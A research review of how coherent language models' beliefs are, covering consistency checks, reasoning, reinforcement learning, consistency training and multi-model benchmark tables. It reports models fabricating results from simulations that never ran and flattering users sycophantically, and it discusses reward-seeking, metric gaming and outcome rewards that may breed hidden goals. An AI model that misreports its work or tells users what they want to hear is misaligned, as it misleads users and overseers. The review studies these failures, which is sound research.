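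One of the researchers replied that the term "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. He or she acknowledged that the team had not studied how often a model makes errors, or whether errors within one transcript agree. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", and the revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues describes its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. The two sides now differ mainly in emphasis on the effect of model size. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that even the narrower measure combines failures with different causes, which would need different remedies.

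Coherence of belief depends more on the amount of variance than on variance's share of the error. Suppose a larger model reduces squared bias from 0.30 to 0.10 and variance from 0.20 to 0.12. Its error-incoherence rises from 0.40 to 0.55, but its answers vary less between attempts and should conflict less often across conversations. Hägele and colleagues report that both bias and variance normally fall as models grow, so their results on the hardest questions don't show that larger models contradict themselves more.

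The commercial models tested were at the frontier in summer 2025, but newer ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have overtaken them. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026. Questions that were hard for o4-mini may be easy for newer models, so the newer models' errors may follow a different pattern.

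*BrainBench* (2026) tested models released between these two generations by repeatedly asking them commonsense questions, and compared how often they were right with how consistently they were right. The ratio of consistency to accuracy was highest for Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, at 0.92, and lowest for GPT-4o mini, at 0.61. But these two models differ in much more than reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the fourth most accurate model and had the second-largest gap between accuracy and consistency, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee consistent answers.

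### Contradictions with reasoning on and off

To find out whether reasoning reduces contradictions, researchers have to compare related answers from the same model with reasoning turned on and off. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) did this with the game 20 Questions, in which a model tried to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. After each reply, the model judged how well each candidate animal fitted all the replies so far. The researchers compared these judgments with probabilities they calculated from the model's own assessments of the individual replies.

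For example, suppose a model initially assigns equal probability to an otter and a beaver. It rates the first reply as twice as likely if the animal is an otter as if it is a beaver, and the second as three times as likely. Together, the replies should make the otter 2 × 3 = 6 times as probable as the beaver. If the model assigns the otter only twice the beaver's probability, its probabilities are inconsistent, whatever the animal turns out to be.

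Without reasoning, all five models in the experiment moved far from the calculated probabilities after a few replies. Turning on reasoning greatly reduced the discrepancy in all three models that had a reasoning mode. Google's Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten replies. This is good evidence that reasoning can make a model's beliefs more coherent. However, the calculation assumes that replies are independent once the animal is known. If two questions are nearly the same, a sensible player shouldn't count both replies in full, so some of the measured discrepancy may not be incoherence.

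Filbry and colleagues also had models identify invented proteins from experimental results. The prompt stated every probability they needed, so this game tested whether they could calculate the right answer. In a simple version, reasoning brought their answers close to the exact ones, and the remaining errors were mostly in arithmetic. The models often rechecked a correct answer for thousands of tokens, so longer reasoning does not always help.

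A harder version required a computer simulation. The models identified this through reasoning, but they had no way to run one and sometimes reported results from simulations that had never taken place. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run its own Python code, its answers became nearly correct.

In both games, the model had the relevant evidence in its context. Filbry and colleagues found much less coherence when they asked three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, about related future events in separate conversations. They used the monotonicity and paraphrase checks and tested whether the probabilities of exclusive outcomes summed to 1. For almost every model and rule, more than half of the sets of answers broke the rule. Asking the questions together made the answers much more coherent, as in Andrews and Sarkar's study of stock returns. Gemini's answers then broke a rule in 10% of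 cases, and Gemma's in one case out of 30.

The researchers did not run this test both with and without reasoning, so it can't show how much reasoning helped. A chain of reasoning can bring related questions into the context, but this helps only if the model generates the right ones and answers them as it would if asked separately. Potash, who also asked each question separately, found that persistent incoherence was unrelated to reasoning length.

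Li and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B only with reasoning turned off. The model's next-word probabilities favored "no" for both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. Its violations were no smaller when it was more confident. Reasoning might remove many of these conflicts, since each involves only two short questions, but the experiment did not test this.

In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025), Freedman and Toni report that leading models of the time often broke basic rules of probability, including those behind the negation and monotonicity checks. Violations remained common even with techniques meant to improve the models' estimates of uncertainty.

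Results about decisions and accuracy are less direct evidence. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment by Liu and others in which models made almost completely rational choices when they reasoned in writing. Without written reasoning, their choices were noisy and sometimes ignored the probabilities. A model could improve this way by making better use of its beliefs, even if those beliefs were no more coherent.

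Reasoning also doesn't improve accuracy on every kind of question. In *BrainBench*, turning on GPT-5.4's thinking mode raised its accuracy on questions about social intent by 26.7 percentage points, but lowered it by 13.3 points on questions about negations and exceptions. Many consistency checks depend on understanding negation, so this is a reason to test coherence separately instead of inferring it from a higher overall score.

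Reasoning can also fail to correct a shared error. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how four models evaluated sources with thinking on and off. Either way, the models treated sources with impossible statistics almost exactly like sources with valid ones. A consistency check could miss this error however long the model reasons.

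## Whether reinforcement learning selects for coherent beliefs

Pretraining scores a language model one token at a time, so a contradiction between two separate texts adds nothing to the loss. Reinforcement learning can reward a whole sequence of actions based on its result, and a contradiction partway through can spoil that result. If agents with conflicting beliefs waste steps and fail more often, training that rewards success should remove the conflicts, and training on longer tasks should remove more of them. Unlike the argument from sure losses, this one doesn't require an opponent offering bets, because conflicting beliefs would hurt performance on the task itself.

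### Which contradictions cost reward

Suppose an agent has to fix a program. While editing, it acts as if a settings file exists and changes a value in it. While testing, it acts as if the file doesn't exist and creates a blank one, which overwrites the change. The test fails, and the agent spends its remaining steps looking for a bug elsewhere. Coherence could have helped here even without accuracy, because an agent that wrongly believed throughout that the file was missing would have written a new file with the right value and might have passed.

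Suppose the same model dates a bridge to 1894 when it plans sightseeing tours and to 1902 when it writes about the bridge's engineer. If no task needs both dates, no attempt fails because they conflict. At least one date must be wrong, and a grader who checks it may penalize it. But that penalty is for inaccuracy rather than for the conflict, and it can't be applied to questions whose answers nobody can check.

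If a share u of training tasks uses both beliefs, and the contradiction lowers the reward on those tasks by c on average, then it lowers the average reward across all tasks by u × c. For the settings file, u might be 0.2 and c might be 0.3, which would lower the average reward by 0.06. For the bridge, u is zero, so the contradiction doesn't affect the reward, however far apart the dates are. Longer tasks help select for coherence because they use more pairs of beliefs together.

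Whether training removes a costly contradiction also depends on how it assigns credit. *The Art of Interrogation* (2026) describes a common method, GRPO, in which a model attempts the same task several times and training scores each attempt by

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Suppose four of eight attempts list the files before testing and succeed with a reward of 1, while the other four don't and get 0. The successful attempts score +1 and the others −1, so training makes listing the files more likely. This makes the model more coherent, but only within a context, because it has learned to list the files and base its beliefs on the listing.

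If all eight attempts contain the same contradiction and fail, every reward equals the average and the group provides no training signal. A contradiction that the model never avoids can therefore survive even though it lowers reward. A similar problem affects hard tasks in general. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), which studies training that rewards only final results, cites a finding that models can lose the ability to solve hard problems because small groups of attempts miss rare successes.

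Different beliefs also earn the same reward if they produce the same visible behavior. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses the game of 20 questions to distinguish giving contradictory answers from changing the secret object during the game. A reward for consistent answers would penalize contradictions, but not a change of object when the new object fits the earlier answers.

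### Long tasks

One commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* found it ridiculous to suggest that agents become less coherent as they become more capable, when the industry is competing on a METR benchmark that, in the commenter's description, measures how long a model can maintain coherence. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long skilled people need for it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though a later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026, METR's estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, about the limit of what METR's tasks can measure reliably.

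These figures are good evidence that models can sustain work on a task. An agent that kept undoing its own edits would not finish a job that takes a programmer a day. But METR scores whether the agent finishes the job and doesn't test whether its answers to related questions agree. An agent can contradict itself, recover by rereading its files and running tests, and still get full credit. It can also finish the job while holding contradictory beliefs that don't affect the work. The figures also don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, since GPT-4 and GPT-5 differ in many other ways.

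A more careful reply in the same discussion accepts that a system could become vastly capable without long-term coherence, but argues that such a system could not solve new problems by chaining together solutions to old ones. This seems right for the beliefs in the chain. Another commenter gives the example of someone who learns a textbook's theorems superficially. They can solve the problems in the book but don't see how the theorems relate to anything else they know, so they have become more capable while their knowledge has become less integrated.

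### The same model before and after

A direct test would be to run the same consistency checks on a model before and after reinforcement learning on long tasks. The closest comparisons either use a different kind of training or measure something other than whether related answers agree.

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) measured logical coherence and found that Mistral models fine-tuned to follow instructions did about as well as their pretrained versions, but that training was not reinforcement learning on long tasks. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) trained agents for formal reasoning with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse attempts. The stability of their answers across repeated attempts rose from 0.661 to 0.919 for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 0.863 to 0.936 for one with 9 billion. The share of problems the smaller model solved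 on all four attempts also rose, from 64% to 92%, so much of its gain in stability could come from being right more often. A model's stable answers to different questions can also still conflict with each other.

Reinforcement learning made little difference to recall in a comparison of four versions of the open model OLMo-2-7B. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that the model failed to recall information from its context 194 times in 400 after pretraining, 58 times after supervised fine-tuning, 49 after preference optimization and 48 after reinforcement learning. In a related model that learned to code by reinforcement learning alone, recall on one test fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 training steps, but a probe reading the same information from the model's internal states showed no clear decline. The model may have kept the information but used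 it less in its answers, which is the opposite of what the selection argument predicts. However, this result comes from a single training run.

Training may also make a model's answers more extreme while leaving its beliefs in place. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) found that probes could recover what three Qwen models had inferred about a hidden process roughly as well after their later training as before it. Using GRPO to reward one distinction in the models' predictions amplified a computation the models already performed. The log-odds grew when there was no term anchoring the model to its original predictions.

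This kind of amplification could make a model fail some consistency checks while still passing others. Suppose a model is asked separately about three outcomes, exactly one of which will happen, and gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Doubling the log-odds changes these to 0.5, 0.16 and 0.06, which sum to only 0.71. The probabilities of each outcome and its negation would still sum to 1, so a tester who used only the negation check would miss the inconsistency.

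One result weakly supports the selection argument. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) trained four versions of OpenAI's o3, from successive stages of reinforcement learning, on invented documents about what graders and other authorities prefer. When asked directly, all four recalled these facts at high rates, with no systematic change between stages. But a measure taken while the models wrote code rose from 75% to 95% in one setting and from 63% to 94% in another. According to the paper, this is consistent with later versions bringing up the trained facts slightly more accurately as they code. Reinforcement learning may have helped the models act on what they could already recall.

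*What Outcome RL Buys* reviews evidence for the same conclusion. Reinforcement learning makes models more likely to succeed on the first attempt, but given enough attempts, the original models solve more problems. Training on a single example can recover most of the gain from a full data set, which suggests that the training changes behavior more than knowledge. Researchers disagree about this, and one study reports that prolonged training expands what a model can solve. If the review is right, rewarding results is unlikely to reconcile facts that a model has stored separately.

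Narrow training can even make a model less coherent. Graham and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with versions fine-tuned on particular kinds of text, including examples of gaming a stated metric. They asked each question repeatedly and found that fine-tuning spread the answers more widely across incompatible positions. The increase ranged from 0.10 to 0.85 nats, and an increase of 0.85 nats multiplies the effective number of positions by about 2.3. A version trained on facts matching Adolf Hitler's biography was as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was.

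The two least coherent versions also lost 16 and 20 points on a test of school mathematics, so general damage may explain part of their incoherence. Mixing ordinary data into the training restored coherence in the two versions where the researchers tried it, both trained on politically slanted economics. Although all of this training was supervised, the results suggest that the effect of reinforcement learning could depend as much on the variety of tasks as on their length.

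### What models say and what they do

If rewarding action made beliefs coherent, a model's actions should at least agree with its stated beliefs. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) asked seven models for the probabilities of events on the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed them the market's probabilities and had them bet. A model that gives an event 60% when the market gives it 80% should bet against it. No model bet in line with its stated belief more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet the wrong way in most cases.

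The market's probability is evidence, so a sensible model would update its own probability on seeing it. This would explain smaller bets, but it would explain a reversed bet only if the model overshot the market. A model that moved from 60% to 75% when the market was at 80% should still bet against the event. The directions of the bets were 85% to 90% correlated between two versions of the task with different goals, so the models acted consistently on something other than their stated probabilities.

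These models date from 2025 or earlier, and later results are better. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) gave models medical cases and asked, in separate conversations, for the probability of disease and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a probability of 30%. If that number reflects everything the model has inferred about them, the patients it diagnoses should be no more likely to be ill than the others. If half of the diagnosed patients are ill but only a fifth of the rest are, the model's decisions reflect information that its stated probability leaves out.

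All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed this test, but some failures were small. Using the model's action as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting disease by an average of 15% for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, and by about 5% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning. Smolin and Wilder likewise found that stated probabilities predicted the decisions of the most capable models well. Both studies compare different models, so neither can show that reinforcement learning caused the improvement.

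Yamin and colleagues also applied the total probability check, and the result is more damaging to the selection argument. Models that did well on the tests of action did not necessarily do well on this check, and no model was consistently the best. An agent can make good decisions without coherent probabilities. Suppose it should treat patients whenever the chance of disease is above 30%. If it squares every probability, it will give 0.25 to a disease that is as likely as not and 0.25 to its absence, which sum to 0.5 instead of 1. But if it also lowers its treatment threshold to 0.09, the square of 0.3, it will make every decision correctly and earn full reward.

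### Rewarding approval

Some rewards depend on whether people like an answer. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that this rewards outputs for their effects on the people who judge them, and so pushes a model to steer those people instead of simply answering honestly. If raters prefer agreement, a model could learn to tell one user that a painting is genuine and another that it is a fake. Each conversation would be coherent on its own, and because each user rewards only their own conversation, the contradiction would not lower the model's reward.

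The model's answers follow the user, but it is less clear that its beliefs do. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes models that answer a factual question correctly when asked directly but agree with a user who prefers a wrong answer. The weights evidently still support the right answer when the question is asked directly. The paper cites earlier work in which this behavior, called sycophancy, increased with model size and with training to follow instructions, but that work doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding approval.

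Pal and colleagues tested whether models defend answers in proportion to their confidence. After each answer, they told the model it was wrong and recorded whether it changed its answer. On a scale where 1 means that a model always resists more when it is more confident and −1 means that it always resists less, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. On difficult science questions, Gemini scored −0.17. Models therefore don't simply follow the user, but their confidence in an answer is only loosely related to how firmly they hold it.

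Some deference is reasonable because a user's opinion can be evidence. If a model estimates that a user is twice as likely to call a painting genuine when it is than when it isn't, the user's opinion should double the model's odds, raising a probability of 0.5 to 0.67. A jump to 0.9 would multiply the odds by nine and contradict the model's own estimate of the user's reliability. *BASIL* (2025) uses this comparison for training. It ranks a model's possible updates by how well they fit the model's stated probabilities under Bayes' rule, then trains the model to prefer the one that fits better, including when the evidence is a user's belief.

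### Training for consistency directly

Under the selection argument, coherence is a by-product of success, so training improves it only where it affects success. BASIL's method instead targets consistency directly. Rewarding consistency can address contradictions that no task would expose, but a consistency check may reveal less once a model has been trained on it.

Irpan and colleagues' consistency training starts with a clean question and a version of it wrapped in an irrelevant cue, such as "I like answer A". In one method, the model answers the clean question, and training then teaches it to give the same answer to the wrapped one. The other method works on the model's internal states. It minimizes the average of

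‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

over the network's layers and the tokens that end both prompts, where h is the state of the model in training and h₀ is the state of the original model.

A preliminary experiment suggested that the second method could work. When the researchers copied the states from the clean question into Gemma 2 2B as it read the wrapped one, the model avoided sycophancy 86% of the time instead of 49%. In training, the two methods then reduced sycophancy about equally in several Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Training on answers did not reduce general accuracy and slightly raised it in two models. It also worked better against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request.

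This training makes a model's answers agree across contexts, but only in the way the paraphrase check requires. It doesn't teach the model to pass the negation check. It also trains the model to repeat whatever it says when asked directly, so if that answer is wrong, the model learns to give it more reliably.

Other methods reward agreement during reinforcement learning. *The Art of Interrogation* scores pairs of answers, one to a question and one to an altered version of it, and converts the scores into a reward for each answer. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) rewards answers that agree across paraphrases and match the known answer. Without the second condition, a model could earn the reward by repeating the same mistake.

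*Thyme* (2025) trained a model to answer questions about images, with one reward for correct results and another for reasoning that agreed with the final answer. Early in training, the average reward was 0.5 for results but only 0.15 for consistency, so many correct answers lacked coherent reasoning. By the end, the rewards had risen to about 0.7 and nearly 0.35. It is unclear from the rise alone how much the consistency reward contributed, since the answers were also becoming more accurate. The effect of rewarding reasoning is easier to isolate in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026). Adding rewards for the quality of reasoning improved the reasoning but left the accuracy of the final answers about the same, so a reward for accuracy alone would have done little to encourage that improvement.

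### The Scientist AI objective

Bengio and colleagues propose making consistency central to training. Their Scientist AI is built around a Predictor, which assigns probabilities to statements in natural language. Training would remove inconsistencies among these probabilities and between them and a fixed dataset.

Many sets of probabilities are consistent, so consistency alone would not determine which probabilities to change. The objective therefore targets the Bayesian posterior, which is what someone would believe after starting from a given prior and updating correctly on all the data. A Predictor that answered 0.5 to everything would be far from the posterior even on the checks it passed.

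The design also changes the data by recording most text as claims made by someone, so "a catalogue called the painting genuine" and "a critic called it a fake" can both be true. The Predictor has to infer whether the painting is genuine, which is a separate, unobserved fact. This would remove the incentive that next-word prediction gives a model to answer differently in the style of each author. Any remaining conflicts between answers would count as errors in approximating the posterior.

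The proposal rules out rewards for what happens after the system gives its answers, which the selection argument allows. Bengio and colleagues expect such rewards to produce hidden goals, and they want a Predictor that has no preference about what its answers lead to. They prove that, under assumptions about the training process and about how rare dangerous Predictors are, training is unlikely to produce one that would cause serious harm despite its safety checks. They reason that such a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in training rewards that pattern.

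The proof is about safety and doesn't establish that a real network would become coherent. Bengio and colleagues argue separately for accuracy, and those arguments depend on further assumptions about engineering and what statements mean. They specify what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve but give no algorithm for it. They also acknowledge that a network's quick answers may be incoherent, and add a second component that proposes intermediate statements for the Predictor to evaluate and average over. Even a perfect approximation of the posterior could be wrong if the prior or the data were poor. The consistency training experiments have much more modest aims, but they have changed how working models behave, while the case for the Scientist AI is so far theoretical.

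## Where the remaining incoherence lies

Current frontier models are not trained in the way Bengio and colleagues propose, yet some contradict themselves much less than others. Violations of coherence could shrink in two ways as models improve. Suppose a weak model's average violation is 0.10 on easy questions and 0.40 on hard ones, or 0.25 overall, while a stronger model's overall average is 0.10. If improvement is proportional, violations shrink by the same factor everywhere, so the stronger model averages 0.04 on easy questions and 0.16 on hard ones. If improvement is concentrated, violations disappear on easy questions but remain on hard ones, so it averages 0 and 0.20.

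The same average improvement in coherence can be spread proportionally across easy and hard questions or concentrated on the easy ones. If it is proportional, testers can still learn something about a model's coherence on hard questions by checking easy ones, but if it is concentrated, a model could pass every easy check and still contradict itself on the questions where people most need the checks.

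Two earlier results suggest that improvement may be concentrated in some areas. GPT-4 improved least on Bayes' rule in the tests by Fluri and colleagues, and Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence fell with model size on easy questions but not on the hardest. Neither result is decisive, because the Bayes' rule test applied a stricter standard and error-incoherence doesn't measure contradiction.

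### How sorting questions can create either pattern

Comparing a model's failure rates on easy and hard questions can mislead if the same failures were used to sort the questions. Suppose a weak model fails coherence checks on a random 40% of questions and a strong one on a random 10%, so difficulty plays no part. A researcher who labels as "hard" the questions that the strong model failed will find that it fails every hard question and no easy ones, so its improvement over the weak model will seem to be entirely on easy questions. If the researcher asked all the questions again, the strong model would fail about 10% of each group, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

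*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) classifies a problem as easy if the model's first answer was right and hard if it was wrong. The study then counts how many hard problems the model solves, and how many easy ones it gets wrong, when it gives more answers. Some of these changes would occur even if the extra answers didn't help, because a second attempt often differs from the first.

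Pooling several models reduces this problem without removing it. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) calls a task hard if the four models under study succeeded in less than 40% of their attempts. When a model acted consistently on a hard task, it was consistently wrong 85% of the time, but the definition alone made a high figure likely. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) uses a more careful measure of difficulty, ranking problems by the results of eight reference models and comparing the rankings from two separate groups of four. Even among problems they had answered correctly, models were less consistent on the harder ones.

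A poor label causes the opposite mistake. Suppose improvement is concentrated, with violations falling from 0.20 to 0 on easy questions and from 0.40 to 0.20 on hard ones. If the labels are unrelated to real difficulty, each labelled group contains equal numbers of easy and hard questions. Violations then fall from 0.30 to 0.10 in both groups, which makes the improvement look proportional.

Real labels can be nearly this poor. Annotators in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) graded questions about Indian financial regulation by the number of reasoning steps each required, but accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of twelve models. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for logic problems. Among the large sets of problems with no solution, every language model did worst or nearly worst on the kind that a standard solving program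 found easiest. The safest comparison uses groups that researchers fixed in advance, for reasons unrelated to the tested models' answers.

### Seven models and a hidden cause

Potash used groups of this kind to test seven frontier models in October 2026, applying the total probability check to records from which a model must infer a hidden fact. In some items, sources of unknown reliability reported on a claim. In others, an inspection log contained evidence about which of three faults a machine had. The hardest items were multi-step claims, which are true only if every part is true. One example is the claim that a publisher is based in a certain building and publishes a certain author who writes about the Cold War. These claims came from an existing fact-checking collection, with the real names replaced by invented ones so that models couldn't answer from memory.

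Each of the three kinds has one version that states every probability and another that describes the evidence in words, such as "most sources are careful". A fourth kind uses tables of counts. Potash left out items whose true probabilities were close to 0 or 1, because coherence would be too easy there.

Every model answered the same 1,590 prompts. If a is the model's direct answer and d is the answer assembled from its other probabilities, the residual is

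r = ln[a / (1 − a)] − ln[d / (1 − d)].

The residual r is the log-odds of the direct answer minus the log-odds of the assembled answer. For a direct answer of 0.6 and an assembled answer of 0.75, r is 0.41 − 1.10 = −0.69. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is a difference of about 2.5 percentage points. The mean residual is the average absolute value of r.

To isolate the persistent part, Potash used the questions asked in three wordings and calculated

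persistent residual² = average of r̄² − σ²/3,

where r̄ is the average residual over the three wordings of a question and σ² is the variance between wordings. Averaging three wordings leaves a third of that variance, which the formula subtracts. If σ² is 0.09 and r̄² averages 0.07, the persistent residual is √(0.07 − 0.03) = 0.2. If a model's answers only scattered around coherence, r̄² would average about 0.03 and the persistent residual would be about zero.

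| Model | Mean residual | Persistent residual | Rewording noise | Average error | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08* | 0.16 | 0.34 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27* | 0.30 | 0.37 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28* | 0.50 | 0.73 | 4,400 |
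| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35* | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1,100 |

The asterisks mark persistent residuals whose 95% intervals exclude zero. Gemini and GLM have the same mean residual. GLM's comes mostly from unstable answers, which averaging would improve, but much of Gemini's remains under every wording. Sol has the lowest mean residual but still shows a small persistent residual. Opus shows none, but its interval runs up to 0.14, so this doesn't show that it is more coherent than Sol.

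In most of the models, the persistent part of the incoherence varied from item to item rather than shifting every answer in the same direction, so users couldn't remove it with a fixed correction.

### Clear and vague evidence

On source and fault questions that stated every number, no model's mean residual exceeded 0.055. These questions are calculations, and all seven models could do them. The differences appear in the other groups:

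| Kind of question | Haiku | Opus | Sol | Haiku's residual divided by Sol's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine faults, evidence in words | 0.110 | 0.055 | 0.044 | 2.5 |
| Reliability of sources, evidence in words | 0.382 | 0.176 | 0.152 | 2.5 |
| Multi-step claims, numbers given | 0.376 | 0.046 | 0.012 | 31 |
| Multi-step claims, evidence in words | 0.798 | 0.230 | 0.164 | 4.9 |

The last column ranges from 2.5 to 31, whereas proportional improvement would make it constant. On multi-step claims, which have the same number of items in both versions, vague evidence accounts for 68% of Haiku's total residual and 93% of Sol's. Sol's remaining incoherence therefore occurs mainly when the evidence is vague. Opus shows the same pattern less strongly. Its residual is about 8 times smaller than Haiku's when the numbers are given and 3.5 times smaller when they aren't.

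Difficulty alone doesn't predict where violations remain, so this isn't quite the concentrated pattern either. Haiku did equally badly on multi-step claims with numbers and on sources described in words, but Sol had almost no violations in the first group and two-fifths as many as Haiku in the second. Sol also improved more on the multi-step claims in words, where Haiku was worst, than on the machine faults in words, where Haiku was already fairly coherent. Violations seem to disappear when the model can answer a question by calculation. But when it has to interpret a word like "usually", it may do so differently each time, even if few steps follow.

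Sol's remaining incoherence is also concentrated in fewer items. Its median gap between the two routes was 0.3 percentage points and its average gap was 1.5, compared with 3.3 and 6.1 for Haiku. DeepSeek's were 0.3 and 2.1, so its two routes nearly agreed on a typical item but were far apart on a few. A tester with a handful of questions could easily miss such failures.

One of DeepSeek's failures came from a table about batteries from two production lines. DeepSeek gave a 67% probability that a battery would keep most of its capacity if charged slowly. That was the rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly, and most of those came from the line that did better with slow charging. DeepSeek's own answers about the two lines were all correct and implied 60.5%. The other models answered this question coherently, and DeepSeek passed the other checks of this kind.

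The comparison of Haiku with Sol has several weaknesses. Each group of multi-step claims contains only 40 tests, and Sol's 0.012 is so close to zero that the ratio is unstable. A residual of 0.03 would reduce it from 31 to about 13. Picking the most and least coherent of seven models also exaggerates the difference between them. DeepSeek and Grok don't fit the pattern, because their improvement over Haiku was slightly larger on vague multi-step claims than on those with numbers.

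The study has a single author, and its estimates of persistent incoherence are based on 83 tests. The models come from different developers and ran at different reasoning settings, so the table doesn't show what happens when a developer makes one model more capable.

### Reasoning length and error

The two most coherent models reasoned the least. Grok, GLM and Gemini wrote about 9 to 18 times as many reasoning tokens and were less coherent, while DeepSeek wrote the most and was the third most coherent. These models differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of reasoning, so Potash also compared answers from the same model. Across questions, the correlation between reasoning length and the size of the residual ranged from −0.22 for Sol to 0.25 for Haiku. Difficult questions could cause both long reasoning and large residuals, so it is better to compare the three wordings of a single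 question. Those correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.13, and none was clearly different from zero.

This is consistent with the evidence from 20 Questions that reasoning reduces incoherence. All seven models reasoned before answering, and Potash measured the natural variation in how much they wrote. Going from no reasoning to some may help a great deal even if going from 4,000 tokens to 5,000 doesn't.

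Residuals were a better guide to error. Within each model, the size of the residual correlated with the direct answer's error at 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this correlation follows from the mathematics, because a residual, like a negation violation, can't be larger than the two answers' combined error. When the residual exceeded 0.5, the direct answer's error averaged 2.2 to 4.8 times its level when the residual was below 0.1, although Sol's figure is based on two cases.

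When the residual was large, the assembled answer was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku, so a large residual doesn't show which answer to trust.

A model with small residuals could still make substantial errors. Sol and Haiku differed much more in coherence than in accuracy. Sol's mean residual was less than a quarter of Haiku's, but its average error was about two-thirds of Haiku's. Some of this error comes from the test, because the "true" answers to vague questions depend on the numbers behind words such as "usually", which the models never saw.

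### The same pattern in other tests

Cho and Koshiyama (2026) also contrast stated and inferred probabilities. In *OptimismBench*, they asked 16 models for the probability that something would succeed and, separately, that it would fail. When the prompt stated the rate, every model repeated it and the two answers summed to 100%. When the models had to judge 60 everyday scenarios for themselves, the sums averaged between 92% and 117%. Reading a number from the prompt is much easier than Potash's calculations, so the perfect result is less impressive than it looks. Averaging also hides errors in opposite directions, and the researchers left out answers of exactly 50%.

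On average, larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones from the same developer. The sums were about 13 points too high for GPT-5.4-mini and 10 for GPT-5.4, but Mistral's larger model did worse than its smaller one. In comparisons of pretrained models with their chat versions, post-training lowered the sums for all five Qwen models and raised them for all four Llama models.

Cho and Koshiyama found a sharper contrast, close to the concentrated pattern, between two other checks. The first requires that two events together be no more probable than either alone. The second supplies evidence in four steps and requires the probability to keep moving in the direction the evidence supports. Across ten languages, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed the first check 8.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 0.5%. Haiku failed the second 30.3% of the time, and in every language its failure rate was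 the lowest of the three models tested, so Sonnet did no better.

Models also contradict themselves about historical dates. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* reports a test in which models compared dates from ancient and recent history two at a time. The researchers found an order that fitted most of a model's answers and counted the answers that conflicted with it. For Llama 3 8B, 26% of answers conflicted for ancient history and 27% for recent history. For GPT-4o, the rates were 13.7% and 1.1%. GPT-4o's rate was about one twenty-fifth of Llama's for recent history, but still about half of Llama's for ancient history. The researchers chose the two periods without looking at either model's answers. However, the models come from different developers, so they may differ in more than capability.

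*Unveiling Selection Biases* (2024) found a similar difference across 57 academic subjects. When the options were reordered or relabeled, stronger models changed their answers more often in subjects where they were less accurate. In weaker models, difficulty made less difference. Measuring difficulty by each model's own accuracy risks regression to the mean, but averaging over whole subjects reduces that risk. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), every model changed more of its choices on hard questions than on easy ones. Jev changed about 30% on easy questions and over 60% on hard ones.

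The best comparison within one family comes from Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They reworded questions from two collections about facts and two about mathematics, and recorded how often a Qwen3 model's results changed with the wording:

| Qwen3 model | SimpleQA (obscure facts) | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 (harder mathematics) |
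|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 8.2% | 41.1% | 47.6% | 27.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 47.2% | 39.2% | 31.7% | 21.5% |
| 8 billion | 35.6% | 31.4% | 20.8% | 9.1% |
| 32 billion | 35.5% | 25.8% | 16.5% | 12.3% |
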